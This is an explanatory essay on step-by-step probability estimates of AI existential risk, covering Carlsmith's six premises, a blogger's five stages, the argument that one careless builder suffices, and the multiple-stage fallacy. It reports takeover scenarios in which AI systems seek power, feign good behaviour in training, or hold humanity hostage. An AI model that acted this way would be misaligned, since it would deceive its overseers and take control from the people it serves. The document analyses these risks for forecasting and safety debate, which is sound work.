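# The "Someone Will Build It Anyway" Argument Against Step-by-Step Estimates of AI Risk

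## How step-by-step estimates of AI risk work

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Philosophers, forecasters and bloggers have tried to estimate its probability. They have no past cases to count, so many of them divide the catastrophe into conditions, or stages, that must all come true, judge how likely each one is, and multiply. The result is a conjunctive estimate, meaning the probability that all the conditions come true.

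Step-by-step estimates of AI risk multiply the probabilities of several stages, and often come out at a few per cent. Some critics think these estimates are too low, because many companies and governments may be able to build a dangerous system and one careless builder would be enough to cause a disaster. Defenders reply that the stages already account for this. Judging who is right requires two rules of probability and a clear understanding of what the estimates multiply.

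### Two rules of probability

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing if another is true. Suppose a commuter keeps notes for 100 winter days. It rains on 30 of them, and the bus is late on 24 of those. On the 70 dry days, the bus is late 7 times. If the commuter doesn't know whether it will rain, the probability of a late bus is 31 out of 100, or 31 per cent. On a rainy day, it is 24 out of 30, or 80 per cent. The rainy-day probability is written P(late | rain), where the bar means "given".

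To find the probability that several things all happen, one multiplies, and each factor must be conditional on the things before it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Rain and a late bus occur together with probability 30% × 80% = 24%, which matches the 24 days in the notes. If the commuter misses the morning meeting on half of those days, all three happen on 24% × 50% = 12% of days. Multiplying the 30% for rain by the overall 31% for a late bus would give about 9% instead of 24%, because rain makes late buses more likely.

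The probability that at least one of several things happens is 1 minus the probability that none of them does. Suppose a house has four old windows, each with a 10 per cent chance of leaking in a storm. If they leak independently, the chance that none leaks is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent, so the chance of at least one leak is about 34 per cent. If they came from one faulty batch and always leaked together, the chance of at least one leak would be 10 per cent.

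Both rules appear in models of AI risk. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, a conjunctive model requires every condition to hold, so the disaster is at most as probable as any one of them. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as each. The entry's example of a disjunctive model is the work of Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Real disasters can combine the two patterns, for example when either A and B together or C alone would cause one.

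### Carlsmith's six premises

The entry's example of a conjunctive model comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Carlsmith asked how likely it is that by 2070 people permanently lose control of the world to AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. When he made the work public in the post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he said the views were his own, not the foundation's.

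He considers what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world that represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining power over people. His argument about these systems has six premises. The table takes its short labels for the premises from Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which disputes the argument but treats it as a leading formulation. Each entry in the last column is the product of the probabilities up to and including that row.

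| Stage | Claim, for the period up to 2070 | Probability, given the stages above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | Building APS systems that would not seek unintended power is much harder than building ones that would, yet still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
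| Power-Seeking | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5 per cent. His 40 per cent for Disempowerment is the probability of a total loss of power if every earlier stage has come true and AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of unintended damage. His probability of Disempowerment as of 2021, with none of those stages settled, is the 5.4 per cent in the last column. Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims, which suits an argument about whether each is true, but only Carlsmith's conditional versions can be multiplied to get the overall estimate.

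The support for the six numbers varies. The 65 per cent for Possibility is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which he does not argue for in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own. For Incentives, he argues that planning and strategic awareness will be necessary or very helpful for many tasks that people want done. Most of the remaining 20 per cent covers the chance that collections of specialised systems do the work instead.

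He found Alignment Difficulty much harder to think about. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek unintended power under any circumstances. But the premise concerns only whether a system behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, and it compares the difficulty of building such a system with that of building a misaligned one that still looks attractive to deploy. He thinks strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and ordinary testing should expose many problems in advance. However, a system might feign good behaviour, and developers might overrate their ability to control a profitable product. Critics and defenders of the estimate disagree about whether "much harder" describes the position of one developer or of all developers.

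Carlsmith's estimate for Power-Seeking goes back up to 65 per cent because, given strong incentives and a hard alignment problem, somebody is likely to be tempted to deploy a misaligned system. He doesn't go higher mostly because he expects smaller accidents to give warning, and because companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid mistakes on the scale of trillions of dollars. On Disempowerment, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage, which he equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of the end of human control. He says he had not thought very much about Catastrophe.

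Carlsmith knew of the objection that long chains of premises give estimates that are too low, and he recast the argument to see whether his answer held. With three premises instead of six, he gets 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5 per cent. He also wrote a positive version, in which each step gives the chance that things turn out well at that point. Adding up its figures in order shows where his 95 per cent chance of avoiding this catastrophe comes from. About 48 points come from worlds in which nobody can build APS systems by 2070 or nobody has much reason to. Another 31 come from worlds in which aligned systems turn out not to be much harder to build than misaligned ones. Only about 16 points depend on people containing the problem after that, or on the outcome not being a catastrophe.

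The total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent when he used low-end and high-end figures for every stage, and his own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he was considering. The product is also a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures for the six stages, so readers cannot tell which of them had changed.

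### The five stages of Bentham's Bulldog

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who writes on philosophy and effective altruism, gives a shorter chain in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone on Earth. Carlsmith lists what must happen for the catastrophe to occur, while the review lists things that could prevent it and gives a probability for each, assuming that the earlier ones have failed.

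| What could prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it does not | Product of the failures so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Present training methods produce aligned systems by default | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Better methods solve alignment anyway | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| People shut the technology down after near-misses | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
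| The AI proves unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

The full calculation is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026. The two rows on alignment lower the result most, together cutting the risk to less than a tenth of what it would otherwise be. The blogger's case for alignment by default is that developers reward behaviour they like across many situations, and that the models trained this way so far are friendly. If that fails, he counts on researchers' ability to run a model repeatedly in the same situation, look inside it, and use weaker AI systems to help with the research. He compares the shutdown stage to the retreat from nuclear power after Chernobyl. In the last row, he doubts that an AI could run all the experiments it would need in secret, and he sees no guarantee that there is a way to kill everyone with few resources. He first put that row at 30 per cent, which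 would make the total 2.3 per cent, but lowered it after learning that advanced models could probably run on a personal computer.

The 2.6 per cent covers only misaligned AI that kills or disempowers everyone. He thinks there is perhaps an 8 per cent chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment by other routes in the near future. His estimate also has no end date, whereas Carlsmith's stops at 2070, so the two totals measure slightly different things.

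The two writers also wanted a number for different purposes. Carlsmith offered his mainly to communicate his best guesses in a form that others could dispute, and he asked readers to hold it very lightly. The conclusion he cared about was that the risk is "disturbingly substantive". The blogger was arguing with people who think doom is nearly certain. He pointed out that five stages at 90 per cent each multiply to only 59 per cent, and five at 80 per cent to about a third, so anyone nearly certain of the outcome must be nearly certain of every stage. He did not find 2.6 per cent reassuring, since by his estimate it makes misaligned AI more likely than a car accident to kill a given reader. He used the number to argue for a large effort in alignment research and against the view that everything short of a global ban is futile.

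### Where the stages locate a disagreement

A total doesn't show the reasons behind it, and two people with similar totals may disagree about almost everything. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah put his own numbers into Carlsmith's argument before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 per cent, which he then revised to about 4. He could trace the small remaining gap between their totals to his greater optimism about possible remedies.

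Carlsmith's and Bentham's Bulldog's estimates make a more useful comparison, though their stages line up only roughly. Before alignment is considered, the blogger's figure is 90 per cent and Carlsmith's is 52, in part because only Carlsmith sets a deadline. Alignment then multiplies the blogger's figure by 0.09 and Carlsmith's by 0.4, and the later stages multiply them by 0.32 and about 0.25 respectively. The blogger's total is lower entirely because he is more confident that developers will get alignment right. He is also more confident than Carlsmith that dangerous capabilities will arrive, and slightly more pessimistic about what follows once misaligned systems exist.

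In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's six premises to 21 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Their median answers were higher than his on Possibility (80 per cent), Incentives (90) and Alignment Difficulty (58), and far lower on Power-Seeking (25), Disempowerment (5) and Catastrophe (40). After three stages they stood at about 42 per cent, double his figure. Their overall estimate was nonetheless 1 per cent. They agreed with him that the technology would be dangerous and hard to align, and parted from him over whether the damage would spread and whether people would fail to contain it. (Their six medians multiply to only 0.2 per cent, because the median of a group's answers to each stage need not multiply to the median of its answers to the whole.)

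Dividing an estimate into stages can also show how one person's mind has changed. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), Robins (2026) revisited an estimate he had made a year earlier from a list of eleven claims, any of which, if true, would undercut the case for doom. He had become more confident that human-level AI was coming soon, and had halved his credence that intelligence brings moral goodness with it, from 30 to 15 per cent. But he raised the chance that people would catch and stop a rogue system from 20 to 30 per cent, because a run of AI incidents had drawn the attention of companies and governments. Overall, his estimate rose modestly, from 37.5 to 42.2 per cent.

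His final figure rose from 3.38 to 17.42 per cent, mostly because he deferred less to other people's judgment, and only partly because his estimates for the stages changed. The year before, he had cut the product of the stages by more than a factor of ten out of deference to history, superforecasters, and the apparent calm of developers and officials. In 2026 he deferred only to superforecasters, giving 60 per cent of the weight to their median estimate of 0.88 per cent by 2050 and 40 per cent to his own product. Readers can tell the two changes apart because he published both the stages and the adjustment.

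## The argument stated premise by premise

The many-actors argument (a working name) is the objection that step-by-step estimates of AI risk are too low because one careless actor among many would be enough to cause a catastrophe. An actor is any company, state or group able to build or deploy a dangerous AI system. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

| Step | Claim | What it is about |
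|---|---|---|
| 1. Several builders | Several actors will be able to build a dangerous system | The world |
| 2. A careless builder | At least one of them will build and deploy one without enough care | The world |
| 3. One is enough | One such failure causes the catastrophe, whatever the other actors do | The world |
| 4. Rated for one | People who make conjunctive estimates judge each stage as if one typical or leading actor were in question | How people make estimates |
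| 5. Conclusion | Their estimates are too low | Both |

The "Rated for one" premise is about what estimators had in mind, unlike the claims about the world, so testing it means reading their definitions and reasons. A person can therefore believe that a careless company is likely to destroy the world and still reject the conclusion, because they think Carlsmith had such a company in mind when he chose his numbers.

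If an estimator really did consider only the leading actor, the estimate leaves something out, because the catastrophe can also happen when the leader avoids it and somebody else does not:

P(some actor causes it) = P(the leader causes it) + P(the leader does not, but another actor does)

If the leader's figure is 20 per cent and the last term is 15 per cent, the right total is 35 per cent. The last term can't be negative, so leaving it out never makes an estimate too high. But it can be tiny if alignment turns out to be hard for everyone or easy for everyone, because the actors then fail or succeed together and the leader's risk is nearly the whole risk.

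Similarly, how much care is enough depends on how hard it is to align a powerful system. Any company takes enough care if ordinary training produces well-behaved systems, and none does if nobody knows how to align a powerful one. The number of actors matters most between these extremes, where care decides the outcome.

### A leaking boat and a leaking dam

Suppose ten people each own a fishing boat, and each boat independently has a 10 per cent chance of sinking this winter. The chance that at least one sinks is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If only one sinks, the other nine crews can keep fishing. The chance that all ten sink is one in ten billion.

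Now suppose the same ten people each maintain one section of a dam above a town, and each section has a 10 per cent chance of giving way. A breach in any section floods the town, so the chance of a flood is 65 per cent. There are as many people as before, and they are just as careless. The only difference is that one failure is now enough to lose everything, which raises the chance of that from almost nothing to 65 per cent.

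The dam also shows the mistake that, according to the argument, estimators make. An inspector who correctly finds that one typical section has a 10 per cent risk of failing is wrong to tell the town that its own risk is 10 per cent. The same method would do no harm at the harbour, because if a typical ship has a 10 per cent risk of being lost, the owners should expect to lose 10 per cent of the fleet.

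Real failures can fall between the two cases, because other people may contain a failure before it does its full damage. Carlsmith's 40 per cent for Disempowerment allows for this, since it implies they would succeed more often than not.

### How its holders put it

Nate Soares of MIRI came close to the argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He put his own numbers into the three-premise version of Carlsmith's estimate and got 85% × 95% × 95%, or about 77 per cent, against Carlsmith's 5 per cent. They differed most on the alignment premise, which Carlsmith put at 35 per cent, and on whether misaligned systems would go on to disempower humanity, which Carlsmith put at 20 per cent.

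Soares expected alignment to be just hard enough that nobody manages it between the time the first team gets a sufficiently capable AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) and "the time that someone else deploys one". He did not claim that it is harder than any problem people have solved before. He added that the first team might also deploy its own system, through incompetence or because its rivals had left it no good option. In one of his examples, a state already has a copy of the code and is running it recklessly, and a more cautious team decides that deploying its own system would be less dangerous.

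In this reasoning, rivals matter mainly because they set a deadline. Carlsmith found the example with the stolen code "pretty imaginable", but he expected a longer interval, with years of work on systems advanced enough to provide evidence about the real problem. He also doubted that one system could easily take over while the rest of the world was building up its own AI, and he identified this as an important source of his disagreement with Soares. Soares thought the case for such a takeover was strong. He argued that an AI indifferent to people could choose among many crude and destructive actions, whereas people trying to end the danger would need a much more delicate one.

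Soares's comments thus contain the claims about the world, but he did not accuse Carlsmith of rating only one developer. His complaint that Carlsmith had multiplied too many cautious numbers is in a separate part of the comments, and it does not depend on how many developers there are. A reader's remark below the exchange gives the many-actors scenario more plainly. Even if the leading laboratories realise that they have failed at alignment and stop, a runner-up that doesn't see why alignment matters deploys its system and destroys the world. (Another reader answered that stopping is still better than pressing on.)

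Yudkowsky stated the claims about the world most directly, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which MIRI publishes in an edited version. Early in the list, he says that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, because a misaligned system at a dangerous level of intelligence kills everybody. He also says that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, "5 other actors" will be able to as well, because GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He shows no calculation behind the two years or the five actors, and elsewhere in the list the followers are six months or a year behind, so the figures are best read as a judgement that the lead will be short.

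He then argues that if every powerful actor held back, weaker ones would still gain the same ability later, unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide. He adds that the leader cannot settle for a weak and harmless system, since others will become able to build a stronger one "and one of them will do so".

Yudkowsky concludes from this that the leader must put an aligned AI to a "pivotal use", one act powerful enough to prevent anybody else from building a misaligned one. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, which he offers to show the scale of the task and does not recommend. This qualifies the claim that one failure is enough whatever the other developers do, because a careful leader who acted in time would stop the careless ones. But it also makes the leader's task harder, because Yudkowsky thinks any system strong enough to stop the others is strong enough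 to be dangerous. The leader therefore has to align a very powerful system, and quickly. Someone who agreed with him would add the risk from the followers and also raise their estimate of the risk from the leader.

The same idea appears outside MIRI. An article in Persuasion, an online magazine, argues that even if one brilliant scientist found a way to make superintelligence safe, nobody could stop another company or country from rushing ahead unless governments intervened. Other writers only imply it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), mentions in the seventh of his ten reasons that careful developers would have to move faster than a large pool of less careful ones. He also calls AI disaster scenarios disjunctive, meaning that there are many bad outcomes for every good one, but that could be true even if there were only one developer.

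Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, comes closest to stating the complete argument in his reply to Bentham's Bulldog's review. He writes that even if the vast majority of superintelligent systems were aligned, a single power-hungry one might hold humanity hostage with a weapon able to kill all organic life. He lists this among the ways to reach catastrophe that the blogger's five stages may miss, which is close to saying that the stages consider typical systems and overlook exceptions. He does not estimate its probability there.

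### If someone builds it, and whether someone will

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a conditional claim, though its title sounds like the many-actors argument. The claim is that if any company or group anywhere builds artificial superintelligence with something like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. *The title is reasonable*, an essay defending the book, points out that a reader can accept this claim and still expect some company to be careful enough to stop in time, or expect the science to improve greatly. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise reads the book as mainly about what would happen if engineers succeeded.

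Harms separates the book's title thesis from its claims that humanity may plausibly build superintelligence with something like modern methods and that people should take dramatic action to stop until they have better ones. He notes that the authors call the title thesis "an easy call" but don't say the same about whether people will build such a system soon. He describes their position as "conditional doom, but also conditional hope".

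The number of actors also matters less to the thesis than the word "anyone" suggests. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the book's website, says that an AI company would almost unavoidably blunder at today's level of competence, and that even the more cautious companies are reckless. If every builder would fail, the number of companies affects whether somebody builds, but not the risk once somebody does. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page calling for an international treaty, uses the number only in the first way. It says that if only one country banned the work, developers elsewhere would carry on "until eventually someone somewhere" built machines much smarter than any human.

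The unconditional risk combines the two questions:

P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds it) × P(catastrophe | someone builds it)

The table below gives a rough division of the staged estimates. The first figure covers the stages before alignment. For Soares, the only such stage is whether APS systems become possible.

| Estimate | Stages before alignment | Catastrophe, given those stages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
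| Soares | 85% | 90% | 77% |
| Carlsmith | 52% | 9.9% | 5.1% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | 90% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

If Bentham's Bulldog became certain that superintelligence would arrive, and changed nothing else, his total would rise only from 2.6 to 2.9 per cent. Carlsmith's would almost double, to 9.9 per cent, but would still be far below Soares's. So "someone will build it anyway" can't close the gap between these estimates if it means only that the technology will exist. To close the gap, the many-actors argument has to show that careless actors make failed alignment or uncontained damage more likely than the estimators assumed, which would raise the figures in the middle column.

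The blogger's 10 per cent chance that nobody builds it includes the possibility of a worldwide ban. Harms argues against lowering an estimate of doom to account for the chance that people stop, because the number then mixes a prediction of what AI would do with a prediction of what people will choose.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat building as something governments can prevent. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they grant that some state might gamble if it saw a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that some governments might never understand the danger. They propose a treaty with monitoring and enforcement, by military force if necessary, and point to eight decades of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons and to the American strike on Iran in June 2025. Whether such a treaty would work is disputed, but their forecast that a careless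 builder will go ahead assumes there isn't one.

### A forecast and an excuse

People also say "someone will build it anyway" to justify building it themselves. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that AI companies are moved partly by the thought "If we don't do it, somebody else will", along with the desire for money. He thinks they are wrong to believe that nobody can halt the race, and he would halt it by restricting access to large quantities of chips and to the energy for data centres. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an OpenAI researcher who sees the danger and earns a very high salary. The researcher might reason that if they left, OpenAI would destroy the world anyway, and that if OpenAI closed, Google would.

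The forecast is about what others will do, but the excuse also requires that one's own contribution make no difference, and the many-actors argument itself counts against that. Suppose the existing companies together have a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a new company adds an independent 10 per cent chance. The total becomes 1 − 0.4 × 0.9, or 64 per cent. The new company adds nothing only if the others are already certain to cause a catastrophe, or if it would cause one only in cases where they would too. A single employee adds much less risk than a company, so the excuse is stronger for the employee, though the effect need not be zero.

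A company has a better defence if it is more careful than its rivals and can use its lead to restrain them or protect people from their systems. This is a different argument, and it requires that a careful company can do something about a careless one. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a related view held by moderates in AI safety, himself included. They put the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 5, 15 or 30 per cent and think that "AI is coming whether we like it or not", so they conclude that they should keep AI companies honest and help responsible ones such as Anthropic stay in the race. MIRI, whose probability he puts at around 95 to 99 per cent, wants a ban.

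Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, thinks people can slow the development of superintelligence but not prevent it, and proposes delaying it until 2040. The essay *On Inevitability* argues that "eventually" is no reason to build now. Given enough time almost anything will happen, including human extinction, but that doesn't justify hastening it. The date also matters to the estimates. Carlsmith's stops at 2070, so a careless builder in 2080 adds nothing to it. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

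## Why multiplying many steps can give too low a number

Critics of conjunctive estimates have another objection, which people often confuse with the many-actors argument. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a 2016 Facebook post by Yudkowsky, describes how someone can make almost anything look unlikely by listing several stages on the way to it, giving each a probability, and multiplying. He had earlier called this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is the common mistake of rating two things together as likelier than one of them alone, and he thought that people who try hard to avoid it can overcorrect.

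The multiple-stage fallacy is a mistake in assigning probabilities to the stages. Even if only one company in the world could build APS systems, an estimator could still give each stage too low a probability and get a product that is too small.

The many-actors argument, by contrast, applies even when the multiplication is correct. Suppose the inspector of the ten-section dam finds that a section has a 20 per cent chance of cracking, and that a cracked section has a 50 per cent chance of giving way. He multiplies and correctly gets 10 per cent for that section. The town's risk is still 65 per cent, because each of the other nine sections has the same chance of giving way.

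The two objections overlap when the stages describe a single developer. Those stages leave out catastrophes caused by other developers, and leaving out routes to catastrophe is one of the errors Yudkowsky lists.

### Six stages for one candidate

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, a statistician known for predicting elections. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on an online reference site, Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each stage, and multiplying six 50 per cent chances gives about 1.6 per cent.

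By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him about a 75 per cent chance of the nomination. If he had a 50 per cent chance of passing each of the two remaining stages, his overall chance would have been 25 per cent. Matching the markets required chances of something like 90 and 80 per cent. Trump won the nomination, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver as later admitting that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

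An event with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happens, so Trump's victory doesn't show that the original forecast was unreasonable, as Arbital's entry acknowledges. The forecast's weakness is its implication that even if Trump surprised everyone four times in a row, he would still have no better than an even chance at the fifth stage. The comparison with the markets is a little unfair to Silver, though, because by March traders knew how strongly Trump was running as well as that he had got through the first four stages. A candidate who had barely got through them would have deserved less than 75 per cent.

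### The three errors

Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog commits the fallacy in his five-stage estimate. He takes over Yudkowsky's division of it into three errors:

- Estimators update too little on the earlier stages. They rate a later stage much as they would have rated it at the start, instead of imagining a world in which everything before it has already come true.
- They neglect alternative routes, and so treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it.
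- They choose middling probabilities, and enough middling probabilities multiplied together will bring any total close to zero.

Silver's forecast is mainly an example of failing to update. Yudkowsky did not think neglected routes had played a critical part in its error, but Arbital's entry points to one. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, so he never had to pass the sixth.

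Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to choose middling probabilities. They have learned that events people call 90 per cent likely tend to happen less often than that, so they hesitate to write 90 per cent for anything. But an estimator who never goes above 80 per cent for any stage can't give a ten-stage event more than 11 per cent, however likely it is. If a ten-stage event really has an 80 per cent chance, its stages must average almost 98 per cent each. Yudkowsky adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

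Harms's case against the blogger rests partly on a phrase in the review about taking "the outside view" on each step, which means judging from general experience of similar cases without going into the details of this one. Harms replies that somebody who is imagining a specific series of events is already deep in the details and can't go back to generalities halfway through. As an absurd example, he points out that to survive a century of superintelligence, humanity must survive 2026, then 2027, and so on. A forecaster who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might give humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving that year. If he treats every year the same way, he ends up with a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Leaving a little doubt at each step makes the risk look higher here because Harms has divided survival, rather than catastrophe, into stages. Critics accuse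 some pessimists of doing this too.

The blogger had anticipated the objection. He wrote that at each stage he explicitly assumed the earlier ones had failed, and that his case differed from Silver's, where a candidate who got through the first three stages would very probably get through them all. Harms answered that trying to condition on the earlier stages does not guarantee doing it well enough.

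The published numbers don't show whether the blogger adjusted enough for the failure of present training methods. He gives better methods a 70 per cent chance of solving alignment after present ones have failed, the same chance he gave the present ones. It looks as if he didn't update, since the failure of the easy approach would probably mean that alignment is hard. But he may have given better methods a 90 per cent chance before assuming that failure, in which case 70 is already a large reduction. If the failure should have brought him down to 40 per cent, his overall estimate would double, from 2.6 to 5.2 per cent.

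### Halving at every stage

In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares wrote that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* stages will be driven towards a total probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ. With six stages that is 1 in 64, or about 1.5 per cent. With three it is 1 in 8, or 12.5 per cent. Carlsmith's 5 per cent falls between the two, close to their geometric mean (the square root of their product) of 4.4 per cent. Soares worried that Carlsmith's probabilities were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

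He then tested his own estimates. He had reached 77 per cent with three stages, and guessed that quickly rating all six would give a lower product. His six ratings were 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 per cent, which multiply to 69 per cent. He took the difference as a sign that he too had failed to raise the later figures far enough, and said his real estimate was higher than both results.

| Who rates the stages | Total with six stages | Total with three stages |
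|---|---|---|
| Someone who puts 50% on everything | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Soares | 69% | 77% |

The table is evidence against the simplest version of Soares's suspicion. If Carlsmith had halved his estimate at each stage out of habit, going from six stages to three would have multiplied his total by eight. The total hardly changed, because he gave the broader stages lower probabilities. But he already knew his six-stage answer when he wrote the shorter version, so the totals may agree only because he wanted to be consistent. His probabilities could also be too low in both versions.

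Using more stages lowered Soares's total by about a tenth, but his total is about fifteen times Carlsmith's. The number of stages therefore explains little of the gap, unless it affects Carlsmith's estimate far more than Soares's.

### What a hidden common factor does

Soares argues that the later steps on a list deserve high probabilities because surprises are evidence. If one or two unlikely steps have already happened, some underlying force is probably at work, and that force will make the remaining steps more likely too.

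As an extreme case, suppose the jelly beans in a jar are all red, all green or all blue, and each colour is equally likely. Someone who wants the chance of drawing 100 blue beans might multiply one third by itself 100 times and get about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The right answer is one third, because if the first bean is blue, all the others must be too.

Usually the common factor is less decisive. Suppose nine out of ten beans in one jar are blue, and one out of ten in another. Somebody tosses a coin to pick a jar, then draws six beans, putting each one back before drawing the next.

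| Draw | Chance of blue, if all earlier beans were blue | Chance that all beans so far are blue | Total for someone who keeps using 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 41% | 25% |
| 3 | 89% | 37% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 90% | 33% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 90% | 30% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 90% | 27% | 1.6% |

Before the first draw, each of the six draws has a 50 per cent chance of being blue. Multiplying those figures gives 1.6 per cent, the same as Silver's result, but the true chance of drawing six blue beans is 27 per cent. The first blue bean makes it 90 per cent likely that the jar is the mostly blue one, so the later draws are likely to be blue too.

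Soares diagnoses the Trump forecast this way. Silver's 50 per cent for the later stages would have made sense if he had learned nothing about the campaign, but Trump's early successes were strong evidence about it. Carlsmith, replying to Soares, suggested that the hidden factor might have been that Trump was a really effective campaigner. He thought a good forecast would make that a separate premise and estimate its probability, while allowing for the possibility that Trump won without it.

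Carlsmith also suggested factors that could link the stages of his own argument. Yudkowsky might be right about AI in general. AI progress might be fast and concentrated in a few hands. Civilisation might be generally incompetent. If one of these is true, several of the six premises become likelier together. But he saw little connection in the world between how hard alignment is and how soon powerful AI arrives, or how well society responds. The best link he could find between those was in the evidence, since a person who turns out to be right about one of them is likelier to be right about the next. (When a common factor links several developers instead of several stages, it works the other way, and lowers the chance that at least one of them fails.)

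Soares argued that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so a world that reached Carlsmith's fourth stage would probably go on to the fifth, Disempowerment. Carlsmith was sympathetic and had been thinking about revising his 40 per cent estimate for that stage. Raising it to 80 per cent and changing nothing else would double his total to about 10 per cent.

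### Routes that skip a stage

The product of the stages is the probability that the catastrophe happens with every stage true. The full probability has another part:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, every stage true) + P(catastrophe, at least one stage false)

Some stages are impossible to skip. People can't lose control of the world to APS systems if nobody is able to build any, and an AI takeover that never does a trillion dollars of damage is hard to imagine. Carlsmith thought almost any story of catastrophe from power-seeking AI would include his last three premises. He saw more room for exceptions in Incentives and Alignment Difficulty. For example, people might get alignment wrong even if it is easy. Soares's main candidate for an exception was somebody accidentally deploying a misaligned system that was never attractive to deploy. He also left room for strange events that break some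 clause in Carlsmith's conditions in ways nobody foresaw.

Carlsmith doubted that routes to catastrophe in which one of the premises is false carry anywhere near half of the risk. If they did carry half, his estimate of 5 per cent would become 10. For these routes alone to raise 5 per cent to Soares's 77, they would have to carry about 93 per cent of the risk. Soares did not claim this. His own figures for the three premises already give 77 per cent, so he disagrees with Carlsmith mostly about how likely the premises are.

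Harms lists routes to disaster that he thinks the blogger's five stages miss. Someone might use an obedient superintelligence to build a bioweapon. People might lose power gradually, as AI outcompetes them or as they give up more and more of what makes them human to keep up. There may also be routes nobody has thought of. The blogger's 2.6 per cent covers only misaligned AI and, as Harms acknowledges, the blogger gave misuse a separate 8 per cent, so the bioweapon route doesn't show that 2.6 per cent is too low. Harms answers that people who want to know whether superintelligence will end in disaster should not care whether the cause is an accident or misuse. Gradual loss of power is a better objection, since each system involved might pass for aligned.

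### Whether it is a fallacy

The multiplication rule is a theorem, so if the conditional probabilities are right, their product is right, however many there are. An estimate can therefore go wrong only if people put in wrong numbers or mistake the product for the whole probability of the event. Under a repost of Yudkowsky's text, one reader complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" leaves unclear whether the fallacy is dividing an event into stages at all or making the particular mistakes Yudkowsky describes.

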